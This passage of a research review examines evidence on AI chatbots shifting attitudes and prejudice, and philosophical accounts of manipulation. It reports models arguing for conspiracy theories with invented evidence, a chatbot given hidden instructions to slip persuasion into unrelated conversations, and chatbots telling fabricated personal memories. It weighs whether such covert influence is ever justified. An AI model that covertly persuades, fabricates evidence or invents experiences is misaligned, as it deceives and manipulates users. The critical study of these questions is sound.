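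In the refugee study, the effects of role-play after two weeks look large, at 5.9 points for support and 9.6 for policies, but neither was significant once Bashardoust and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. They calculated that a proper test of the policy result would need about 200 people per group, roughly twice as many as they had. The results are therefore weak evidence that the effect lasts, but they don't show that it disappeared.

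In trials on hostility between American political parties, the effects faded more clearly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats who talked with a chatbot playing a typical Republican felt 0.46 SD warmer toward Republicans afterwards, but only 0.05 SD warmer a week later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot claiming to be from the other party warmed people most when it agreed with them on an issue. Almost every effect had disappeared after a month. When the chatbot claimed to be from the participant's own party and disagreed, polarisation, measured as the gap in warmth between the parties, fell mainly because people cooled toward their own side rather than warmed to the other.

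How the chatbot talks to people may matter too. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, report that when a chatbot argued against people's political views, they warmed more toward human opponents if it also listened actively and was receptive.

An assistant that people use every day could counter the fading by repeating the conversation. Crabtree and Bashardoust both suggest this, but their trials tested only a single session. AI could also be a first step toward human contact. Lira Luttges and colleagues offered participants a choice between spending three minutes with a real supporter of the other party and spending three minutes contemplating their own death. After talking with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the person, compared with 61% after a chat about cats and dogs. The effect is modest, but it is an effect on behavior, and a real acquaintance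 can last longer than a chat.

### Willing participants

Most people in these trials were paid volunteers from online survey panels. Jeboda's participants received $9 an hour and had to type at least ten words in every round. A hostile resident of the city would have no such reason to stay, and Rabb and colleagues recognise that their method can't work on people who won't talk to the chatbot. If only one hostile resident in four agreed to a conversation, and it closed 17% of their distance from neutral, as a 1.7-degree gain would, the average reduction would be about 4%. That is far below the one-seventh (about 14%) that the district needed.

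Participants might also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Rabb's bare warning made the desired answer obvious but had much less effect than the conversation, which is good evidence that this doesn't explain the change in conspiracy beliefs. Crabtree's trial has no such safeguard, because its control group had no contact with the persuader. Like most researchers who study prejudice, these teams did not ask the people targeted by it whether anyone treated them better.

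### Persuasion in either direction

A developer could use the same method to make people more hostile or to make them believe falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. The four experiments included 3,996 people, and fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of their theories as false.

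In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with permission to lie, had almost the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Compared with people who heard the case against the theory, those who heard the case for it rated the model's arguments as stronger and found the model more informative and less adversarial.

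After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. This is reassuring about the participants, who all received the correction, but someone spreading a conspiracy theory would not correct the claims afterwards.

Costello and colleagues found that telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments helped much more. The model still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. Part of the reason is that in 15% of conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

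The developer's choices also matter. When four newer models had permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

The prejudice trials used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gpt-oss 20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can run. Developers have since released much more capable models, and the newer ones in the conspiracy experiments mostly changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had. Today's models might therefore reduce prejudice more than the published effects suggest. The conspiracy experiments measured belief only on the day of the conversation, so they don't show whether the reduction would also last longer.

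It may be harder to make people more hostile towards a group. Jeboda and colleagues instructed one version of their chatbot to stress the differences between immigrants and other Americans, and independent readers confirmed that it did so in 98% of its conversations. Afterwards, participants were no more inclined to see immigrants as a separate group. This was one trial with a slightly left-leaning sample, so it gives little reason to expect the same result in a city where many people are already hostile.

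Requiring a model to be accurate would not protect the minority in such a city. The rule would stop the model from inventing burglaries, but it would not apply to a statement like "I don't like them", which is neither true nor false. The model could also follow the rule while recounting only real burglaries committed by members of the minority. Somebody would have to choose which attitudes the assistant should encourage and include them in its instructions.

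## Could an AI move the attitudes of a whole population?

Suppose the developer instructs the assistant to promote friendliness toward the minority. A resident who discusses the minority with the assistant will probably feel a little warmer toward its members afterward. For attitudes across the city to change, a large share of residents must have such conversations, and the warmth must last or the assistant must keep renewing it. Getting people to have these conversations seems to be harder than persuading them, which AI systems already do very well.

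### Better than champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

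The AI systems were more persuasive than skilled, well-prepared humans. The 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, picked the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something non-political, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, raised agreement by 6.9 points, and AI beat them by 5.9. AI was also better at fundraising, which was the canvassers' own job. In the fourth experiment, people discussed Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Those who talked with AI then gave the charity about 15 pence more out of a £1 bonus than those who talked with a canvasser.

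The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. A debater's typical message had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

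A flood of claims may be less useful against prejudice, where stories seem to change people's feelings more than facts do.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again, typically about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

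### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Hackenburg's participants had signed up for a paid discussion. Velez and colleagues tested whether an assistant can persuade people while they are using it for other things. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used the chatbot without those instructions, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

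Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot on a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden arguments would have shifted it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested economic questions on the home screen. By the end, that share had risen to 60%. The team paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might encounter the topic even less.

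Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from people who received an argument, it was about 0.07 SD for each of them, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for an argument received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their attitudes shifted no more. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

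A developer could make the remarks longer or more frequent, but even with this restrained version, users were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD). They did not use it detectably less during the trial.

On the American thermometer, 0.034 SD is about 0.7 degrees, half of what the imaginary district needed. That shift would move a resident who rates the minority at 40 7% of the way to neutral.

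### From basic income to prejudice

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it. A resident who has disliked the minority for 30 years may be harder to move, in which case even 0.034 SD is too optimistic.

The subject might also come up less often. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work in another 4.5%, but immigration came up in only 0.3%. Questions about one minority in one city would presumably be rarer still.

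However, the assistant wouldn't have to wait for anyone to ask about the minority. A bedtime story with a kind neighbour from the minority can show the group in a good light without making any argument, whereas it is hard to argue for basic income without mentioning it. The trial is weak evidence about that sort of influence because its chatbot was instructed to argue. Favourable mentions, the only kind the city's assistant would make, may also be easier to work in than unfavourable ones. The chatbot worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, and it moved opponents toward the policy by 0.057 SD but supporters away from it by only 0.022 SD.

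### Stronger models and better positions

AI models are still becoming more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models with a campaign video for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with the models raised it by 20.3 on average. An earlier trial in a similar setting, with an older model, found no difference between AI and human persuasion.

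Developers can also train models specifically to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. They estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computation shifts attitudes about 1.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%, but both also made the models less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

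None of these improvements gets people to start talking to a chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. Generating the chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 must go to finding people willing to listen.

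The developer in the city doesn't have that problem, because most residents already open the assistant every day. Velez and colleagues' participants had known the chatbot for only a month, and the team changed its instructions but did not train the underlying model to persuade. A company could give people longer to get used to its assistant, train the model to persuade, and choose which sources it draws on, so it could exceed the eight-week result. But doubling the effect would still produce only 0.068 SD, and the effect would have to be ten times as large to match one open conversation.

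### Changing what people see

A social media feed can reach people who never raise the subject. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X who agreed to install a browser extension for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model scored the political posts in their feeds for eight kinds of content, including hostility toward the other party and support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved the highest-scoring posts down in some people's feeds and added more posts of this kind to other people's feeds.

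People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (uncertainty range 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more hostile posts cooled by 2.5 degrees. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. People with the calmer feeds also felt less angry and less sad while scrolling, which an assistant aiming to increase overall happiness would count as a gain in itself. That difference had disappeared by the final survey.

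*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later and much longer trial, found smaller effects. It tested five ways of re-ranking feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 American election. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and another added news from reliable outlets. Taken together, the five methods reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. Well-being did not detectably change and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so happiness alone might not justify re-ranking feeds.

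Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made such a change for everyone, because their extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and could not change what others posted. If calmer posts got more attention, politicians and journalists might write more of them. That is plausible, but earlier experiments inside Facebook and Instagram did not detectably change polarisation when they put feeds in chronological order, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources.

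The trials of feeds and hidden arguments used different methods on different topics, but each lasted weeks or months while people went about their normal lives, and each shifted attitudes by about 0.03 SD. Although neither trial concerned ethnic prejudice, 0.03 SD is a better starting guess for covert influence on a whole population than any estimate from a paid ten-minute conversation.

### Suggested sentences

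An assistant can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

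In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied the effect of such assistants with 2,582 people, on subjects that included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes moved toward the assistant's position by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, which is a large effect for a few suggested sentences. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, as Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than showing people ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

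*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People in that study accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had already chosen which ideas they considered. A resident who drafts a complaint about a noisy family next door might reject a sentence praising the minority but accept one saying that the walls are thin, which would make the complaint about the building instead of the family. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

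Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that if enough people use the same biased model, it could sway a whole population. This could happen only if they write about the issue often enough, and most residents of the city seldom write anything about the minority. Those who do may be the ones with a grievance, so the model would influence few people, but perhaps the most relevant ones. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since the experiments measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task.

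### A calculation for the city

Open conversations change people's attitudes much more than hidden hints do, so the developer's best approach might be to ask residents repeatedly to talk. The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose 60% of residents agree to a conversation every five weeks. Each conversation warms them by 0.12 SD, as in the trial of AI canvassing about undocumented immigrants, and half of whatever warmth they have built up disappears before the next one. The first conversation takes a resident to 0.12 SD, which falls to 0.06. The second takes him to 0.18, which falls to 0.09. The peaks approach

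0.12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.24 SD,

and from there he falls back to 0.12 before each new conversation. Averaged over the whole city, including the 40% who never take part, the shift swings between 0.072 and 0.144 SD. If residents had their conversations on different days, the city's average would stay somewhere between those figures.

If attitudes follow a bell curve and "hostile" means at least one standard deviation more negative than the original average, 15.9% of residents are hostile at the start. The table shows how many would still be hostile if everyone's attitude shifted by the average amount and stayed there.

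| Average shift | Where the figure comes from | Still hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 15.9% |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of hidden arguments, if they worked equally well on prejudice | 15.1% |
| 0.05 SD | One AI canvassing conversation with every resident, five weeks later, on the cautious estimate | 14.7% |
| 0.072 SD | Repeated conversations, lowest point | 14.2% |
| 0.144 SD | Repeated conversations, highest point | 12.6% |

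In the best case, over 30,000 fewer people in a city of one million would count as hostile. But a shift of 0.144 SD is only about 3 degrees on the thermometer, so these people would move from just below the cutoff to just above it, and their neighbours might not notice the change.

The calculation also probably overstates the assistant's effect, because it assumes that the effects of separate conversations add up, that nobody gets tired of them, and that nobody switches to another assistant. A resident who enjoys one conversation about the minority might resent the tenth. The 60% comes from a trial of hidden hints and the 0.12 SD from a trial of open conversations. Both trials used paid participants, and unpaid residents would be unlikely to match both figures. The best evidence that the effects don't add up comes from the basic-income trial, where participants who received more arguments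 did not change their attitudes more, though those arguments were brief remarks.

How quickly the effect fades is also uncertain. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 SD to 0.101 SD in three weeks, slightly faster than the calculation assumes. In the earlier British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If residents kept 40% of their warmth between conversations instead of half, the city's average would vary between 0.048 and 0.12 SD. The lower figure is about 1 degree, which would be too little for the imaginary district.

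Over longer periods, though, halving the effect every five weeks overstates how fast it fades. At that rate, less than 1% would remain after ten months, but people who had talked with AI in the debating trial still had about 15%. Persuasion may fade quickly at first and then slowly. If a small part of each conversation's effect lasts for years, and those parts add up, an assistant that kept persuading people could shift the city's attitudes further than the table's estimate.

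The calculation leaves out the influence residents have on one another. Trials that assign individuals at random cannot easily measure this, because the treated people go home to friends and families who have not changed. Someone whose whole street had become 3 degrees warmer might revise his idea of what his neighbours approve of and behave better as a result. Social influence could also reduce the effect, if residents who never spoke to the assistant talked their friends out of what it had told them.

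### Changes nobody designed

Whole populations do change their attitudes, sometimes by much more than this. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022), Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji used more than 7.1 million tests from the Project Implicit website to track Americans' attitudes. Between 2007 and 2020, the biases people openly reported fell on every subject, by 22% (age) to 98% (race). Automatic associations about sexuality, race and skin tone also became less biased, but those about age, disability and body weight hardly changed.

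The trend then stopped. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) added data from 2.5 million people tested between 2021 and 2024 and found that bias had risen on all seven subjects it examined, which now included transgender identity. Young people, who had led the earlier decline, generally showed the largest increases.

Some of the percentages make the reversal look bigger than it is. Openly reported racial bias rose by 79%, but from close to zero, so the increase was only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.03 SD. Some groups changed much more, which a national average would mostly hide. Conservatives' openly reported bias against transgender people rose by about 0.3 SD, while liberals' fell slightly.

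From 2007 to 2024, people's stated preference for straight over gay people fell by about 0.42 SD, even after the recent rise. This is nearly three times the highest point in the city calculation. A shift of that size would cut the share of hostile residents from 15.9% to about 8%.

The website's visitors are volunteers, many of them students. Charlesworth and colleagues could adjust for changes in visitors' age, politics and other recorded traits, but not for everything that draws people to such a site. The causes are also uncertain, though the team suspects that political rhetoric and a series of social upheavals encouraged hostility after 2020. In *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) reject two popular explanations for young men's falling support for gay rights: that they have become more religious and that they have become more conservative.

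These trends show that attitudes across a country can change, but they are a poor guide to what one assistant could do. Over 18 years, people heard about gay rights from relatives, colleagues, courts, churches and television, and many of those influences reinforced one another. An assistant would be only one more influence, and the others could easily outweigh it. If the city's racial attitudes drifted by 0.03 SD in four years, as the country's did, the drift could cancel or double an effect the size of the one Velez and colleagues found. To tell whether the assistant had made a difference, the developer would have to exclude a randomly chosen part of the city from the effort.

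## When is changing someone's attitudes manipulation?

If the assistant did warm the whole city by 3 degrees, residents who found out how might still complain that it had manipulated them. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to consider, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Much influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and philosophers disagree about how much of it is manipulation.

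Their disagreement matters for a system that can choose its technique. Imagine that the city's minority includes refugees, and that the assistant wants a hostile resident to feel warmer toward them. It could:

- correct a false belief by showing him accurate burglary figures
- tell him a true personal story about a refugee who lives nearby
- lead him through a role-play in which he flees his home and arrives at a border
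- fit its argument to his moral profile, for instance by appealing to loyalty because he cares about loyalty
- slip arguments in favour of refugees into its help with essays and holidays.

Assume that the assistant says openly that it hopes to change his mind, except when it slips arguments into other conversations.

### Four accounts and their counterexamples

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. In one of its examples, your friends know that you love martinis and worry about your weight. They secretly arrange for you to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and you decide not to drink that evening. The articles are accurate and you agree with the decision, but Susser and colleagues think your friends manipulated you, because they interfered in your decision without your knowledge. An influence can be open even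 if people don't understand the psychology behind it. For example, a smoker can see what a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet is for, even if he can't explain why it works.

Guilt trips are a problem for this definition. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes Janice, whose father thinks New York is too dangerous for her to visit. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. None of this is hidden. Susser and colleagues would answer that an open influence is coercion if the person can't resist it, and otherwise persuasion by bad reasons. But Janice could have gone, and most people would still call her father manipulative.

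The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative, whether or not it is hidden, if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) gives a similar account based on respect for that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives wearing smart clothes to a job interview as a possible counterexample to accounts of this kind. The clothes reveal little about how the applicant usually dresses, and they influence the interviewer without much reflection, but few people would call wearing them manipulation.

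Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, but "sufficiently" needs explaining. He thinks it could be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. Susser and colleagues object that if the influence was justified, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, and so was not manipulation by his definition.

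Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of three ideals: having true beliefs, feeling emotions that suit the situation, and paying attention to what matters for the choice at hand. Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The calorie articles are a counterexample, if the friends did manipulate you, because the articles left you better informed and your worry was reasonable. Nagging is another, because a teenager can nag a parent into buying a phone without causing any false beliefs. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) tries to cover such cases by including pressure that leads people to act against their better judgement.

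In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk looks at how manipulators choose their methods. They want someone to do, think or feel something, and they don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness but changed it to indifference because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan meticulously.

On this account, parents who use whatever trick works to get a toddler into a coat are manipulating the child. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat "manipulation" as a criticism. The calorie articles are a harder case. If your friends chose them because they contained good reasons not to drink, your friends didn't manipulate you by Klenk's definition, though you might feel tricked when you found out.

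### Can software manipulate people without meaning to?

Susser and colleagues think manipulation must be intentional, because people expect accidents to influence them but don't expect anyone to meddle secretly in their decisions. Noggle's original account sets a condition that is even harder for an AI to meet. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* restates it as the view that manipulators make people fall short of standards the manipulators themselves endorse. It is hard to say which standards, if any, a language model endorses. Other philosophers avoid this difficulty by asking whether the resulting belief or feeling is actually faulty.

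Sunstein's definition mentions only the influence and the person's capacity for reflection, so it could apply to software with no intentions. Klenk's definition requires an aim, but *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* allows for influence that is neither intended nor accidental, such as the influence of a system optimised for some result. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* goes further and argues that technology can manipulate people even if it has no agency.

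The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people buy more or stay longer. It may end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One solution is to blame a designer who took too little care to prevent this.

That suits the city well. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) cites a definition on which a system intends a behaviour if it reasons or plans about how that behaviour will affect some objective. An assistant that works out when to mention a heroic refugee would meet this definition, but one that has only learned from feedback that certain phrases go with lower hostility might not. The resident could receive the same sentence from either, and in both cases the developer chose the objective and could have tested for such effects. The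 resident's complaint may therefore depend less than the definition does on whether the software has intentions.

### The five techniques compared

| Technique | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Faulty state of mind | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate correction | No | No | No | Depends why the assistant chose it |
| True personal story | No | Probably not | Only if it lets him think an unusual case is typical | Depends why the assistant chose it |
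| Role-play | No | Possibly | Only if it stirs feelings that the facts don't warrant | Depends why the assistant chose it |
| Argument fitted to his moral profile | Yes, if he doesn't know about the fitting | Probably not | Yes, if the assistant's own standards reject the argument | Depends why the assistant chose it |
| Arguments slipped into other conversations | Yes | Probably | Only in making him think they are there to help with his task | Depends why the assistant chose it |

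Every entry in the last column is the same because Klenk's test concerns how the assistant chooses its method. Suppose the assistant tries true and false burglary figures on different residents, then keeps the true ones because they reduce hostility more. This resident has learned the truth only by luck, since the assistant would switch to a false figure if one worked better next month. On Klenk's account, the assistant is manipulating him even though its statistics are accurate, and any system that simply maximises warmth or happiness would be manipulative whatever it said. A developer could avoid this by requiring the assistant to pick only methods that show people real reasons, even when another method would work better.

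If the assistant does choose corrections for the right reason, none of the four definitions counts them as manipulation. Taken together, the corrections could still mislead people. Some residents will have false beliefs that flatter the minority, and an assistant that corrects only the unflattering ones will leave people with a distorted picture. An auditor could fairly easily check whether it corrects errors in both directions.

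Role-play, which had the largest effects in the refugee trials, is harder to judge. It works mainly through imagination and feeling, but so does the ordinary moral argument of asking someone how he would like to be treated that way. Compassion also seems a fitting response to a refugee's journey. Still, twelve rounds of immersion may give the resident little chance to reconsider. The assistant could reduce this risk by explaining afterwards how typical the scenes were and asking the resident what he now thinks of them.

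A resident who hears the fitted argument knows what the assistant is trying to achieve but may not know how. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues call this secrecy of means, as opposed to secrecy of intent. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and an assistant that aims only to increase total happiness would treat loyalty that way. Yet people often adapt their arguments to their listeners without manipulating them. If some of the refugees worked as interpreters for the country's army, loyalty is a good reason to welcome them, and the assistant can say that it raised the point because the resident cares about loyalty. It would lose little persuasive power by saying so, since tailoring seems to make AI only slightly more persuasive.

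The accounts disagree most about arguments slipped into conversations on other subjects. If the arguments are sound, Noggle can object only that the resident misunderstands why they are there, and Klenk might not object at all. Susser and colleagues are more convincing here. A resident who asks for help with an essay reasonably assumes that the assistant chose its examples to improve the essay. He doesn't know it is also trying to persuade him, so he has no reason to ask what it left out or to look for opposing arguments.

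### Can an AI tell a personal story?

A chatbot can relay a refugee's story truthfully, but it is harder to defend a simulated personal story of the kind Crabtree and colleagues asked their model to tell. For example, the assistant might write, "When I was a boy, a refugee family moved in next door." Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite a common definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

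A resident who thinks he is chatting with a person will believe the story about growing up with refugee neighbours, which is plain deception if someone intended it. A resident who knows he is chatting with software probably won't believe that the assistant had a boyhood, but he may still assume that something like this happened to somebody and treat it as evidence of what refugees are like. If nobody ever had those neighbours, he has a false belief about refugees, the group the assistant is trying to change his attitude toward.

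Announcing the aim beforehand doesn't solve this. Susser and colleagues describe a manager who gets her sales team to work late by threatening to fire them, though she has no power to do so. The team know she is influencing them but are wrong about how, and Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation. An invented memory works the same way. It also gives the resident a false belief and reveals nothing about real refugees, so Noggle and Klenk would have grounds to object too.

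Fiction that people recognise as fiction is different from a fake memory. The assistant could begin a story with "imagine a family", or it could pass on a real refugee's account with her permission. Nobody knows whether these would be as persuasive. A trial could test this by presenting the same story to some people as the chatbot's own experience, to others as fiction and to others as a real person's account.

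### Arguing back

Telling people that they are talking to an AI removes one deception, but it may also make them easier to persuade. In a study reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who disagreed with them. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought their partner was a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

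In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said it can't hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with AI, and became more open to its position because they weren't defending their own.

This could be a problem for influence that relies on people weighing reasons. People test an argument by thinking up objections, and if they don't, they may accept a weak one. An assistant could then offer only honest reasons and still benefit from the lapse in scrutiny. By Sunstein's definition, that would be close to manipulation, especially if the developer knew about the lapse and relied on it.

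But people argue back to save face as well as to weigh reasons, so a resident who feels no need to win may listen more fairly. Tomaino's published summary doesn't show whether people check the arguments less or are just less defensive. An experiment could test this by varying the quality of the arguments. If believing that the partner is an AI makes weak and strong arguments more persuasive by the same amount, people are probably checking less. If it helps mainly the strong ones, they are probably just less defensive.

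The effect might also be smaller for prejudice, since most people care more about who lives next door than about exercise times. In the meantime, an assistant could ask the resident for his best objection and soften its position if the objection is good. That would make the conversation more like an exchange between people. If Broockman and Kalla are right that deep canvassing lasts because it makes voters think hard, inviting objections might also make the change last longer.

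### Does a good aim excuse the means?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. Hardly anyone would object, but if he could have got the answer without manipulating her, he arguably should have. On this view, there is still a moral reason not to manipulate her, but saving the city outweighs it.

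To use this excuse, an assistant would have to show that honest methods would not work. But in the basic-income trial, open conversation worked far better than hidden arguments, so hiding the aim from residents who are willing to talk is both morally worse and less effective. Hidden arguments have an advantage only with people who would refuse an open conversation, and those people have the strongest grounds to object to being influenced this way.

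Some people who resist the assistant in the moment would still thank it later. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision, and so serves a choice the woman made herself. The resident who is ashamed of flinching at his neighbours is a little like her, but the one who is content to dislike them is not.

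*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to manipulation. The first, following Kant, is that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The second is that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than the person does, so the choices they make for that person tend to be worse. This objection is much weaker when the aim is to change someone's prejudice than when it is to change their diet or savings. Someone may be the best judge of what they should eat, but their hostility toward a minority also affects its members, whose lives they know less well than their own.

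Another defence, that influence is unavoidable, isn't enough to show that a particular influence is innocent. The assistant has to name the heroes of its bedtime stories, so the defence is that it may as well choose names that make children friendlier. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything) with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The bedtime stories are far more innocent than that, but they must be innocent for some other reason.

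The philosopher Shlomo Cohen takes a more relaxed view. He argues that manipulation is not inherently bad and often works as a "lubricant" in social life, as when someone calms a nervous guest without explaining what they are doing. That seems right about small kindnesses between people who can return them, but it applies poorly to an assistant that a million people consult for other purposes. Patricia Greenspan, another philosopher, suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a particular relationship. Here the terms are fairly clear, because the resident came for help with his essay.

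### Making people better without asking

Philosophers have debated a more drastic version of this plan, called moral enhancement, which usually means using drugs or other biomedical methods to improve people's motives or conduct. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued for it in 2008 because technology increasingly allows a few people to do catastrophic harm, while human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups. They thought that if safe and effective moral enhancements ever existed, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory, like education or fluoride in drinking water, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer. The city has the same problem, since the most hostile residents are probably the least likely to accept a conversation about refugees.

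Prejudice has been part of this debate from the start. Also in 2008, Thomas Douglas gave a strong aversion to certain racial groups as an example of an emotion that a person might rightly choose to reduce in himself. In 2012, Sylvia Terbeck, Savulescu and others reported that a single dose of propranolol, a heart drug, removed automatic racial bias in a trial of 36 white volunteers, but did not change their stated attitudes. The trial was small, and other effects on the same measure have faded within days, so this is very weak evidence that a pill could make anyone treat other people better.

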